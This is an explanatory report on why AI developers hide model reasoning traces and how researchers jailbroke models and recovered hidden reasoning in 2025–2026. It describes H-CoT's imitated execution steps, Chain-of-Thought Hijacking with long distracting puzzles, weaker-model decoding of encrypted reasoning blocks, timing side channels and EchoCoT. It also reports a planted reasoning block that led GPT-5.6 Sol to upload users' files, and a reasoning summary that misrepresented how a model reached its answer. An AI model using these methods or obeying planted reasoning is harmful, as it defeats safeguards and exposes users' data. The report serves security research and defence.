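OpenAI hid the raw trace of o1, its first reasoning model, from the start. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains the decision largely in terms of monitoring. The company hoped to read traces for warning signs, such as a model trying to manipulate a user. This requires the model to write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train it to follow content policies or please readers in the trace. Without that training, the trace may include text that the company doesn't want users to see, so it hid the trace. OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage as factors.

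The explanation does not mention jailbreaks, although the same announcement reports that o1-preview gave safe answers 93% of the time on a test set of jailbreaks and difficult cases, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. OpenAI credited the improvement to teaching the model the safety rules and how to reason about them. That training probably also makes the trace more useful to an attacker, because the model may go through the rules in the trace before it decides how to respond.

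In ChatGPT, another model summarised o1's reasoning trace for users. The API returned none of the reasoning, as Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, though customers still paid for it.

Anthropic first made the opposite choice, showing users the raw trace when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) argues that a visible trace helps people check answers and helps researchers notice when a model's reasoning contradicts its answer. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had not trained the trace to read like a normal answer. In the rare cases where a trace contained potentially harmful material on subjects such as weapons or cyberattacks, Anthropic encrypted only the relevant part, which shows that a developer can deal with unsafe text without hiding every trace.

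The same announcement warns that malicious users might use the visible reasoning to plan better jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the evidence for this as anecdotal, and adds that the extra information could make it easier to look for ways round the safeguards. Of the three companies, Anthropic makes the most direct statement about jailbreaks, yet it chose to show the trace in this release.

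Anthropic began to summarise traces with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. In its launch announcement, it presented the summaries as a way to condense long reasoning. Only about 5% of traces needed condensing, and the rest were short enough to show in full. Customers who wanted all the raw text could ask the sales team. Leaving 95% of traces readable suggests that Anthropic wasn't mainly worried about attackers. But in its API documentation from the same period, it described the summaries as "preventing misuse", and it uses the same words for its current models. Anthropic doesn't say what misuse it means, which could be jailbreaks, distillation or both.

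Google gave product reasons for hiding traces. In May 2025, it replaced raw traces with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers, having already removed them from the Gemini API. Developers complained in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum, and received a reply that VentureBeat attributes to Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. Kilpatrick wrote that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app, so summaries made it a better product. He accepted that developers had good uses for raw traces and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He didn't explain the earlier removal from the API or mention jailbreaks or distillation.

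### Distillation as a motive

In 2026, preventing distillation became a prominent reason to hide reasoning traces. A competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, but the reasoning traces are more useful for training because they show how to work through a problem.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. DeepSeek's technique doesn't require access to the real trace, so hiding the trace can't prevent it. About 13 million of the exchanges belonged to MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic says targeted coding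 and tool use.

In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to get Gemini to write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in other languages. It says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces. The report treats the summaries as one of the obstacles the attackers faced, but doesn't say that Google introduced them to prevent such copying.

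The plainest statement of the motive comes from Anthropic, which writes in *Preserved thinking*, a support article about changes to its API in 2026, that it encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent unauthorised distillation. On several models, the API now also checks that nobody has altered the earlier part of a conversation before the encrypted reasoning comes back. Anthropic applied this check first to accounts created from 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. It also has a separate refusal category for requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, one of the categories in which it charges for blocked requests.

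Preventing distillation is therefore the best-supported reason for today's restrictions, at least at Anthropic. For OpenAI's original decision, the record better supports monitoring and keeping unsafe text from users, though its mention of "competitive advantage" may also have referred to distillation. Jailbreak resistance has the weakest support of the three motives. It may not have mattered least to the companies, however, since a developer may prefer not to draw attention to a weakness.

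The motives also overlap. Anthropic argues that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Someone who wants forbidden answers could then use the copy instead of jailbreaking the original. Hiding traces could therefore reduce misuse by making distillation harder, even if it did nothing to stop jailbreaks.

### H-CoT and imitated reasoning

The main evidence that a visible trace helps attackers comes from *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 50 dangerous requests in ten categories, including drug offences, cybercrime and human trafficking, worded as if they came from people preparing educational material. In January 2025 they sent each request to o1 ten times through ChatGPT, and o1 produced harmful content in 0.8% of the attempts.

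At the time, ChatGPT displayed o1's summarised reasoning as a series of short steps. Kuo and colleagues divide these into "justification" steps, in which the model assesses whether its policies allow it to answer, and "execution" steps, in which it works out what the answer should contain.

The researchers first rewrote the cautious statements in o1's justification so that they approved the request, and added the altered version to the prompt, but o1 consistently refused. They then left the safety reasoning alone and added an imitation of the execution steps to the prompt, modelled on what o1 had displayed for harmless questions. This attack succeeded in 94.6% of attempts, and the average harm rating, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 0.04 to 4.30.

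According to the abstract, refusals fell from 98% to below 2%. The attack on o1 still failed in 5.4% of attempts on average, but some of these failures may have been evasive answers, which the researchers counted separately from refusals.

Kuo and colleagues think the altered justification failed because it prompted o1 to compare the request with its policy. In their view, the imitated working gave o1 a task to continue, so it tended to skip that comparison. They support this with an argument from information theory, which they call an analogy, not a formal proof. Their explanation resembles the idea of competing objectives described by Wei and colleagues, because the model's training to solve problems works against its training to refuse.

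In the failed first attempt, the attackers fed o1's safety reasoning back to it, which didn't help them. They needed its ordinary problem-solving reasoning, so a developer who hid only the safety reasoning would have left the main material for this attack visible. Visible safety reasoning might still help attackers by revealing what leads the model to refuse, as Kuo and colleagues argue, but these success rates don't measure that effect.

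The researchers also tested four other models. The table compares H-CoT with SelfCipher, an older attack that doesn't use the target's reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning the user could see | Success without an attack | SelfCipher | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Summary | 0.8% | 32.0% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | Summary | 1.2% | 34.0% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini, through the API | None | 8.4% | 75.4% | 98.0% |
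| DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace | 79.2% | Not tested | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Full trace | 91.6% | Not tested | 100% |

The o3-mini result is the most informative about hiding because the API showed no reasoning for this model. Kuo and colleagues instead used the imitation they had written from o1's summaries, and it worked in 98% of attempts. Hiding one model's trace therefore doesn't prevent the attack if attackers can see the reasoning of a related model. They describe the attack as somewhat weaker on o3-mini than on o1, and suggest that reasoning specific to each model would work better, but their figures show higher success and harm ratings on o3-mini. Because o3-mini was an easier target to begin with, this comparison can't show that hiding had no effect.

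For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, the trace made much less difference because both models answered most of the dangerous requests without any attack. The researchers could feed back these models' full reasoning, including the justification, without setting off refusals. They suggest that these models' developers may have prioritised safety less in training than OpenAI did.

Kuo and colleagues advise developers to hide safety reasoning and to remove policy details from the execution steps. They welcomed a change to the web version of o3-mini, which began showing "None" instead of its reasoning for some dangerous queries. But they call for stronger defences against imitated reasoning, because the attack also worked on models whose reasoning they had not seen or used.

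Later models seem to resist H-CoT better. Another group retested the attack and found success rates of 60% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% on o4-mini, 66% on Grok 3 Mini and 11% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The group used its own implementation and a different set of requests, so better training may not explain the whole difference. Hidden reasoning can't easily explain Claude's low figure, since Anthropic still showed most Claude 4 traces in full at launch.

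### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), who are independent of ProAct's developers, report the retest in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, a study of an attack that doesn't require the attacker to read the trace. The attack surrounds a harmful request with a long, harmless puzzle, so that the model spends most of its reasoning on the puzzle before it reaches the request. The reasoning often lasts more than five minutes.

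The idea came from a small experiment that gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The model complied with 27% of the requests when its reasoning was cut to almost nothing, 51% with its normal reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged extra reasoning. The wording of that prompt may account for part of the last increase, but the result goes against the expectation that more reasoning makes a model safer.

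On four commercial models, the full attack succeeded far more often than H-CoT or two other attacks on reasoning models, Mousetrap and AutoRAN. The success rates all come from the same 100 requests and the same judging method.

| Model | Mousetrap | AutoRAN | H-CoT | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 69% | 60% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 47% | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 61% | 66% | 100% |
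| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 5% | 11% | 94% |

Zhao and colleagues explain the attack by what they call refusal dilution. They studied Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model whose activations they could read. By comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless requests, they found a direction, $v_{refusal}$, associated with refusing. They then measured how strongly the model's state at the end of the prompt pointed in that direction:

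$$\mathcal{R} = \langle h_{last}, v_{refusal} \rangle,$$

where $h_{last}$ is the list of activations at the last input token and the brackets denote the dot product. A higher $\mathcal{R}$ means a stronger tendency to refuse.

To test whether this direction influences refusals, the researchers removed it from the model's activations. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 11% to 91%. When they added the direction during harmless requests, the share it answered fell from 94% to 1%.

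They then varied the length of the puzzle reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, $\mathcal{R}$ fell for harmful requests and hardly changed for harmless ones. They attribute the fall to the harmful words becoming a smaller part of what the model attends to. For example, a 50-token request makes up about 5% of the text with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but only about 0.1% with 47,000. These percentages only illustrate the idea, because a model doesn't attend to every token equally. But the researchers did find that attention moved from the request to the puzzle.

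This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that reasoning improved o1's resistance to jailbreaks. Reasoning about safety rules may help a model refuse more reliably, while reasoning about a puzzle may make it lose track of the request.

The evidence for dilution is weaker for commercial models, because outsiders can't read their activations and because tests on GPT-5-mini showed no clear effect of allowing more reasoning. On 50 requests, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at the model's minimal reasoning setting, 76% at the low setting and 68% at the high one, differences of only two to four requests. Zhao and colleagues point out that the setting may not directly control how long the model reasons. Either way, a developer could not have stopped the attack by choosing the minimal setting.

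Whatever the exact mechanism, hiding the trace wouldn't remove the weakness. A long puzzle would distract the model in the same way if the user saw only the final answer.

The search for a good puzzle did use some information about the trace, because a helper model revised each prompt based on whether the target had refused and how long it had reasoned. Even if a developer hides the text of the reasoning, token counts can still reveal its length. Anthropic bills for these tokens, and OpenAI's API can report how many were used. A provider could hide the counts, but customers could then no longer check their bills, and a long delay before an answer would still suggest long reasoning. An attacker who couldn't measure the length at all would still know whether the model had refused.

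### What hiding the trace removes

Hiding the reasoning trace works most directly against harmful text in the trace itself. If a model works out dangerous instructions in its reasoning and then refuses in its answer, an attacker who can read the trace already has the instructions. Removing that text protects against the leak regardless of how the attacker got the model to write it, but only if it happens before the text is displayed. Kuo and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 display harmful answers and the reasoning behind them, then withdraw them with an apology, which left time for a user to save the text.

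Hiding the trace also withholds the model's explanation of why it refused, which an attacker could use to decide what to change. How much this protects the model is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same model, with the same number of queries, and vary only whether the attacker sees the raw trace, a summary or nothing. Neither H-CoT nor Chain-of-Thought Hijacking made that comparison. The TAP attack worked just as well without a graded score, which suggests that more feedback doesn't always help. But a trace could be more useful than a score, because it can show the model's reasons for refusing as well as how close the attack came to working.

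Showing a summary of the reasoning protects less than showing nothing. H-CoT used only summaries of o1's reasoning. Any Anthropic API customer can turn summaries on, so leaving them out by default does not stop an attacker. Attackers can also study the full reasoning of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. Imitations based on o1's reasoning also worked on o3-mini, which suggests that imitations based on one model may work on another, although Kuo and colleagues did not test transfer from an open-weight model to a closed one.

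Many jailbreaks don't use the reasoning trace, so a developer who hides it still needs other defences against them. SelfCipher succeeded on o3-mini in 75% of attempts when the API showed no reasoning, though its average harm rating was only 1.4 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for H-CoT. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 using only information about which requests they flagged.

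OpenAI's monitoring argument suggests that hiding the trace could help against jailbreaks even if attackers would gain nothing from reading it. If the company can leave the trace untrained because no user will read it, the trace may be a more accurate record of the model's reasoning. The company could then use it to look for misuse, including successful jailbreaks, but people outside the company can't make the same checks.

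The argument also holds only if the trace is a reliable record. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said its results suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their reasoning. This limits what a monitor, and probably an attacker, can learn from the trace.

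## How hidden reasoning was recovered in 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer returned raw reasoning traces through their APIs, partly to prevent distillation. They still sent customers an encrypted copy of each trace, and between May and October outside researchers found several ways to read them. They did this without breaking the encryption, by getting a model to write out a trace it could already read.

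### What an encrypted reasoning block contains

A model does better on a long task if it can still see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI reports in *How two settings tripled our ARC AGI 3 scores* that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark partly because the test software discarded the model's reasoning and, as the history grew, its older actions.

Many API conversations are stateless, meaning the provider stores nothing between requests and the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time. This saves the provider storage and suits customers who don't want it to retain their data. In these conversations, the provider can't keep the reasoning on its own servers, so it encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request.

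*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting block. The block starts with a header, which may identify the model and the encryption key. The header is followed by a random number used only once, the encrypted trace, and an authentication tag, which lets the provider detect any change to the block. The companies don't publish their designs, so this description is partly inferred from the blocks. Without the key, a customer can learn little from a block except its length, which grows with the amount of reasoning.

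### Green's replay and side-channel tests

The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend testing these blocks and described the results in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026). Whenever he altered a block, the API returned an error. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in a different conversation, and even from a different account. OpenAI's also accepted blocks that a different model had produced. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning.

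An API could accept a block without the model using it, so Green tested whether the model used the contents. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. He then sent the resulting block to a new conversation on another account, where GPT-5.5 produced the same number without being asked for it. When he had instructed the model to keep the information secret, however, it usually didn't reveal it after the replay either. Green had shown that blocks could be moved between conversations and accounts, but he had no reliable way to extract their hidden text.

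Green also found a side channel. He put a secret in an application's instructions, told the model not to reveal it, and gave it a task that needed much more reasoning if a particular binary digit of the secret was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the length of the reasoning block revealed the digit. Response times gave a similar signal, so the method should also work through an ordinary chat window.

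Green ran 80 trials to read one byte, ten for each of its eight bits. At that rate, a secret of 1,000 characters would take 80,000 requests, though fewer trials per bit might be enough. He recovered secrets from test applications but no system prompts belonging to OpenAI or Anthropic. He concluded that the models he tested had no system prompts when used through the API, although they readily generated plausible fake ones. Better encryption wouldn't close this side channel, because the leak comes from how long the model reasons.

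Green reported both results to the companies. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and his scripts reached it too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in either, but said it might warn application developers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was fine, but advised both companies to stop blocks from working across conversations or accounts before somebody found a serious use for them.

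### Weaker models as decoders

Panfilov and colleagues found such a use within about two months. A company's models differ in how firmly they refuse to reveal their reasoning, and the cheaper ones tend to have weaker safeguards. The researchers took a block produced by a strong model, attached it to a request to a weaker model from the same company, and used a jailbreak to make the weaker model copy the reasoning in the block into its visible answer. They never asked the strong model to reveal anything, so its refusal training made no difference, and monitoring requests to it would also have missed the attack.

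The method depended on which models could read each other's traces. In July 2026, any Gemini model the researchers tested could read the traces of any other, and the GPT-5.6 models could read those of earlier OpenAI models. The Claude models could also read one another's traces, except those from Claude Fable 5, which only Fable 5 could read. This exception suggests that a provider could prevent its other models from reading a model's traces.

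The difficulty of extraction depended on the weaker model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a single fixed prompt was enough for all the traces in the main test. With GPT-5.6 Luna, extraction required several different prompts, repeated attempts and ways to get around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 long traces with Haiku would cost only about $720.

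### Checking a copy without the original

A model asked to copy hidden reasoning might invent something plausible instead, and the researchers had no originals to compare with. As a check, they compared the length of each extracted trace with the number of reasoning tokens billed for the original. They gave each model 120 programming problems, extracted the traces, and sent each extracted trace back to the model that had produced the original to get a token count from the API.

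In a summary on the website of the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of extracted to billed tokens was 1.00 for all three companies. Between 82% and 89% of the extracted traces were within 5% of the original length. The extracted traces were about five times as long as the summaries that the APIs provided.

A second group used the same method and got similar results. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the traces extracted from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within 1% of the reported length. The check is less precise for GPT-5 mini because OpenAI's API rounds the count to steps of 64 tokens, and the researchers counted anything within one step as a match.

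Made-up reasoning would be unlikely to have the right length on problem after problem, although matching lengths don't prove that the words are the same. Some of the extracted text also contained passwords and personal details that were missing from the visible conversation, which would be hard to explain if the weaker model had invented the text.

The providers' own summaries are a less dependable check, because some of them misrepresent the reasoning. For one mathematics competition problem, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working towards the answer in a series of geometrical steps. In the extracted trace, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before working anything out.

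### Harmful text behind a harmless answer

Developers may leave the reasoning trace untrained so that they can monitor it. An attacker who recovers the trace may therefore find things that the model would not put in an answer.

Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this with a question about car theft, worded so that the visible answer would only advise manufacturers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave that advice, so a filter that checked only the answer would have had nothing to block. The decoded trace, however, named makes of car that are easy to steal and described the weaknesses thieves use. This is one example on a subject the press has covered widely, so it does not establish how often a trace would contain seriously dangerous instructions.

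The researchers also warn that exposed traces could reveal how a model decides to refuse, which would give an attacker the kind of help discussed in the previous section. They did not test whether recovered traces made any jailbreak more successful.

### Private data in blocks that users cannot read

The encrypted blocks also put customers at risk. Developers often publish records of their sessions with coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks by themselves), and these records can include the blocks. A developer can remove passwords from the visible text but can't see whether the hidden reasoning repeats them.

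Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They decoded 315,320 blocks and used a language model to search them for private information, which appeared in only 0.3% of the blocks but in 4.9% of the sessions. They found 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information.

Some of the sessions were benchmark tests that used invented people, which inflates the figure for personal information. In sessions from real users alone, the researchers recovered 704 private items, including 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Of the 704 items, 64 did not appear in the visible conversation. The model may have brought them in from its memory of earlier sessions, or the users may have deleted them from the text before publishing it.

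Attempts to clean up a session were a common cause of leaks. When a user asked an agent to remove sensitive information, the agent would reread the conversation and, in its hidden reasoning, list the items to remove. The researchers advise people to delete all reasoning blocks before sharing a session, and to treat any credentials in sessions they have already published as exposed.

Blocks could also carry instructions that the user couldn't see. In one test, the researchers had a model reason about an instruction to upload users' files to an outside server, then placed the resulting block in an unrelated conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked for a script to edit a presentation, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one that also uploaded the file, apparently because it treated the planted reasoning as its own. An attacker could publish a session containing such a block, and anyone who resumed it would see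 nothing suspicious in the conversation.

### Tying blocks to a conversation

All three companies acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told Wired that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. He denied that the researchers had accessed Anthropic's infrastructure or recovered encryption keys or personal data from its systems. The paper doesn't claim they did. The researchers used models to read the blocks and got the personal data from files that users had published.

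The main fix was to tie each block to where it came from. Panfilov and colleagues say that the providers did this by, for example, adding session information, so that a block is valid only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. Anthropic's check for changes to earlier parts of a conversation appears to be a similar measure.

The simplest version adds the customer's account number to the data that the authentication tag protects. If a different account sends the block, the API rejects it. This stops strangers from decoding published blocks, but customers can still decode their own, which is enough for distillation.

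A stricter version also ties each block to the one before it. The researchers propose attaching a value to block $n+1$ that depends on the reasoning $\tau_n$ in block $n$. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$a_{n+1} = H\bigl(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, H(\tau_n \,\|\, s_2) \,\|\, s_1\bigr),$$

where $\|$ means joining pieces of data together, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are extra values mixed in, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. If an attacker moves a single block into an invented conversation, the fingerprint no longer matches. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in the original order to another model that accepts it, so this makes extraction more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

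Strict checks also interfere with ordinary use. Customers switch to a cheaper model partway through a task, start two branches from one conversation, or shorten a long conversation to save money. All of these actions change what surrounds a block. The researchers suggest checking only the order of the remaining blocks after a conversation has been shortened, which takes less work but allows more changes.

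If providers kept the reasoning on their own servers, customers would receive only a random identifier and would have no block to replay. But providers would have to pay for storage and run a more complicated API, and would find it hard to promise to keep no data. Deleting the reasoning after each turn would avoid these problems, but the ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that models would perform worse on long tasks.

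None of this protects blocks that people have already published unless the provider also retires the old keys. Retiring them would make the old blocks permanently unreadable, but it would also stop honest customers from resuming saved sessions. Panfilov and colleagues propose a transition period in which verified owners could have their blocks reissued.

They also point out a limit of all these fixes. A model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so someone may be able to get it to copy that reasoning out. They therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden".

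### EchoCoT

*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang et al., 2026), published in the same month, exploited this remaining weakness by extracting reasoning from the same model that had produced it, within a single conversation. The method needs no encrypted block and no weaker model, so tying blocks to a conversation or storing them on a server would not prevent it.

Providers often drop a model's reasoning once it has answered, but keep it while the model is using tools, because the model needs it to finish the task. In EchoCoT, the attacker supplies one of these tools and uses the tool's responses to press the model for a more complete copy of its reasoning. A second language model improves the wording of these responses on practice questions. To judge how close each copy is, the attacker relies on two things that APIs commonly return: the number of reasoning tokens and a summary of the reasoning. The length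 error is

$$E_{len} = \left|\frac{|\hat{c}|}{|c^{*}|}-1\right|,$$

where $|\hat{c}|$ is the length of the copy and $|c^{*}|$ is the reported length of the hidden trace. A copy of 900 tokens from a trace of 1,000 has an error of 0.1.

Qu and colleagues first tested the attack on three open models, where they could compare the copies with the real traces. They counted a copy as near-verbatim if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the original's tokens matched exactly. The table shows how often each version of the attack produced a near-verbatim copy on 360 test questions.

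| Version of the attack | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply asking for the reasoning afterwards | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EchoCoT, written by hand | 36.1% | 1.7% | 20.8% |
| EchoCoT, improved using token counts | 50.6% | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| EchoCoT, improved using token counts and summaries | 66.4% | 30.8% | 41.9% |

The best version recovered between 30.8% and 66.4% of the traces. In one case, it copied a trace of more than 21,000 tokens with only small differences in notation, in three of 1,132 lines. Success required several exchanges, and no copy from the first tool call was close enough to count.

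The last two rows also measure how much a signal helps an attacker, by comparing the same attack on the same three models with and without summaries. The summaries raised the success rate on all three. The attacker used them only to score each copy, by checking how many of the summary's words it contained. This suggests that a summary can help an attacker recover the text it was meant to replace. The comparison covers only the extraction of reasoning, so it doesn't show that summaries help with other jailbreaks.

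These tests also indicate that a matching length is good evidence that a copy is genuine, though better evidence for some models than for others. Of the copies that were about the right length, about 97% also had the right words for DeepSeek, 92% for GLM and 78% for Qwen. These shares are calculated from the numbers of successes and failures that Qu and colleagues report across four sets of questions.

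The results on closed models are less certain. The researchers tried the attack on 400 questions with each of five Gemini and Claude models, and between 9.5% and 36.5% of the copies were within 10% of the reported length. The real success rate could be higher, because the researchers had to count tokens with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from the provider's, and even a perfect copy could seem to have the wrong length. The rate could also be lower, because the attack made several copies for each question and kept the one closest to the reported length.

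The copies generally agreed with the providers' summaries. Copies within 30% of the reported length contained 85% to 99% of the claims in the summaries, depending on the model. But a model that wrote a new explanation of the same solution could also cover most of those claims.

EchoCoT also returned what seemed to be part of a system prompt from OpenAI's o4-mini, and the text matched a previously published version. The researchers told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings.

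### Hiding the token count

Qu and colleagues tested several defences on the three open models, using 100 questions. The table gives the average share of traces that the attack recovered nearly verbatim. For the last column, the attacker improved the wording again with the defence in place.

| Defence | Attack not adapted | Attack adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | |
| Delete the reasoning after each tool call | 0% | Not tested |
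| Tell the model in its system prompt not to reveal reasoning | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Hide the number of reasoning tokens | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Hide all token counts | 12.0–15.0% | Not tested |
| Report an inaccurate number of reasoning tokens | 13.0–17.0% | Not tested |

Deleting the reasoning stopped the attack completely, but the researchers consider it impractical because models need their reasoning to continue after a tool call.

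Hiding only the number of reasoning tokens achieved much less once the attacker adapted. The API still reported the total, so the attacker could estimate the number of reasoning tokens by subtracting the visible ones. Hiding every count prevented this, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would then have to fall back on the version written by hand. That assumption may be too optimistic, because Green's tests showed that response times and the size of the encrypted block also reveal how much a model has reasoned, and an attacker could use either instead.

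The test with inaccurate counts assumed that the attacker didn't know they were inaccurate. An attacker who knew might rely more on the summaries.

The instruction in the system prompt was the most effective practical defence. The adapted attack recovered nothing from Qwen or GLM but still recovered 29% of DeepSeek's traces. The provider would have to add the instruction, because the attacker here is the customer, who normally writes the system prompt. It isn't clear how well the instruction would work on closed models, whose developers already train them not to reveal their reasoning.

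### Xint's route through compaction

OpenAI's August fix left a gap in compaction, a feature in which a model compresses a long conversation into a single encrypted item so that it can continue without the full history. Xint, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws, found the gap that same month and published the details on 26 October, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

The fix stopped customers from sending one model's reasoning to a different model. But compaction ran on the model that had produced the reasoning, so the fix did not apply. Xint found that the reasoning could end up inside the compacted item, which older models still accepted. It generated reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol, compacted it, and got GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to repeat the contents. According to Xint, this worked at every level of reasoning effort it tested.

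OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, but did not describe the fix publicly. Panfilov and colleagues had already warned that it was hard to shorten a conversation while keeping strict checks on its blocks. The provider has to let some information pass from the old conversation into the shortened version, and in this case the reasoning passed too.

Xint argued that the flaw could have allowed large-scale distillation, though Xint did not train a model on what it extracted. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken up an effort by others to extract hidden reasoning from its models.

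### Rebuilding a trace from its summary

Someone who wants reasoning as training data may not need the real trace. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) distinguishes attacks that expose an existing trace, such as replaying encrypted blocks, from trace inversion, which generates a plausible trace from what the user can see. With trace inversion, the provider has nothing unusual to detect, because the attacker only asks ordinary questions and keeps the answers.

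Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tingwei Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries for 10,000 questions. They trained a separate model to expand these into full reasoning traces, then used the traces to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone.

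The rebuilt traces were useful even though they probably differed a lot from the originals. When Qu and colleagues tried a similar method on their three open models, it never produced a near-verbatim copy. This difference matters little for distillation, where any sound reasoning will do, but it would matter more to someone planning a jailbreak. A rebuilt trace gives a plausible account of how the model might have reasoned, but it can't reliably show what made the model refuse.

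## Answers that leave out the usable detail

A developer can also withhold the usable part of a dangerous answer, for example by having the assistant explain in general terms how computer worms spread without giving code.

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could fail. OpenAI's o3 refused a blunt request for technical details about igniting fireworks, but answered in full when a request for the same details read like an engineering exercise. Many questions in biology and computer security are also "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could serve an honest or a harmful purpose.

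### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's alternative, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each answer:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

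Here $h$ is the answer's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's policy has a safety score of 0, and a borderline one scores between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative.

Suppose the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation might be just as safe but score 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. But a more detailed answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get a reward of 0.72, so the method works only if the grader gives answers with borderline details a low enough safety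 score.

OpenAI also changed the grader's policy. The old policy required models to refuse anything resembling a request for instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would be "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but may not give targeted help. The model should still refuse to give even general information if the user states a harmful aim.

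The reward depends only on the final answer, so the missing details could still appear in the model's hidden reasoning.

### Effects on safety and helpfulness

To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in how they were trained on safety. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use questions and was about as safe as the other version on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crimes, although the researchers think the additional failures were probably less serious.

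Its safe answers were also more helpful. The largest gain was on malicious prompts, where the average helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores 2.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers from the safe-completion and refusal-trained versions to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-trained answers as safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. The clearest benefit is therefore to helpfulness, without a loss of safety.

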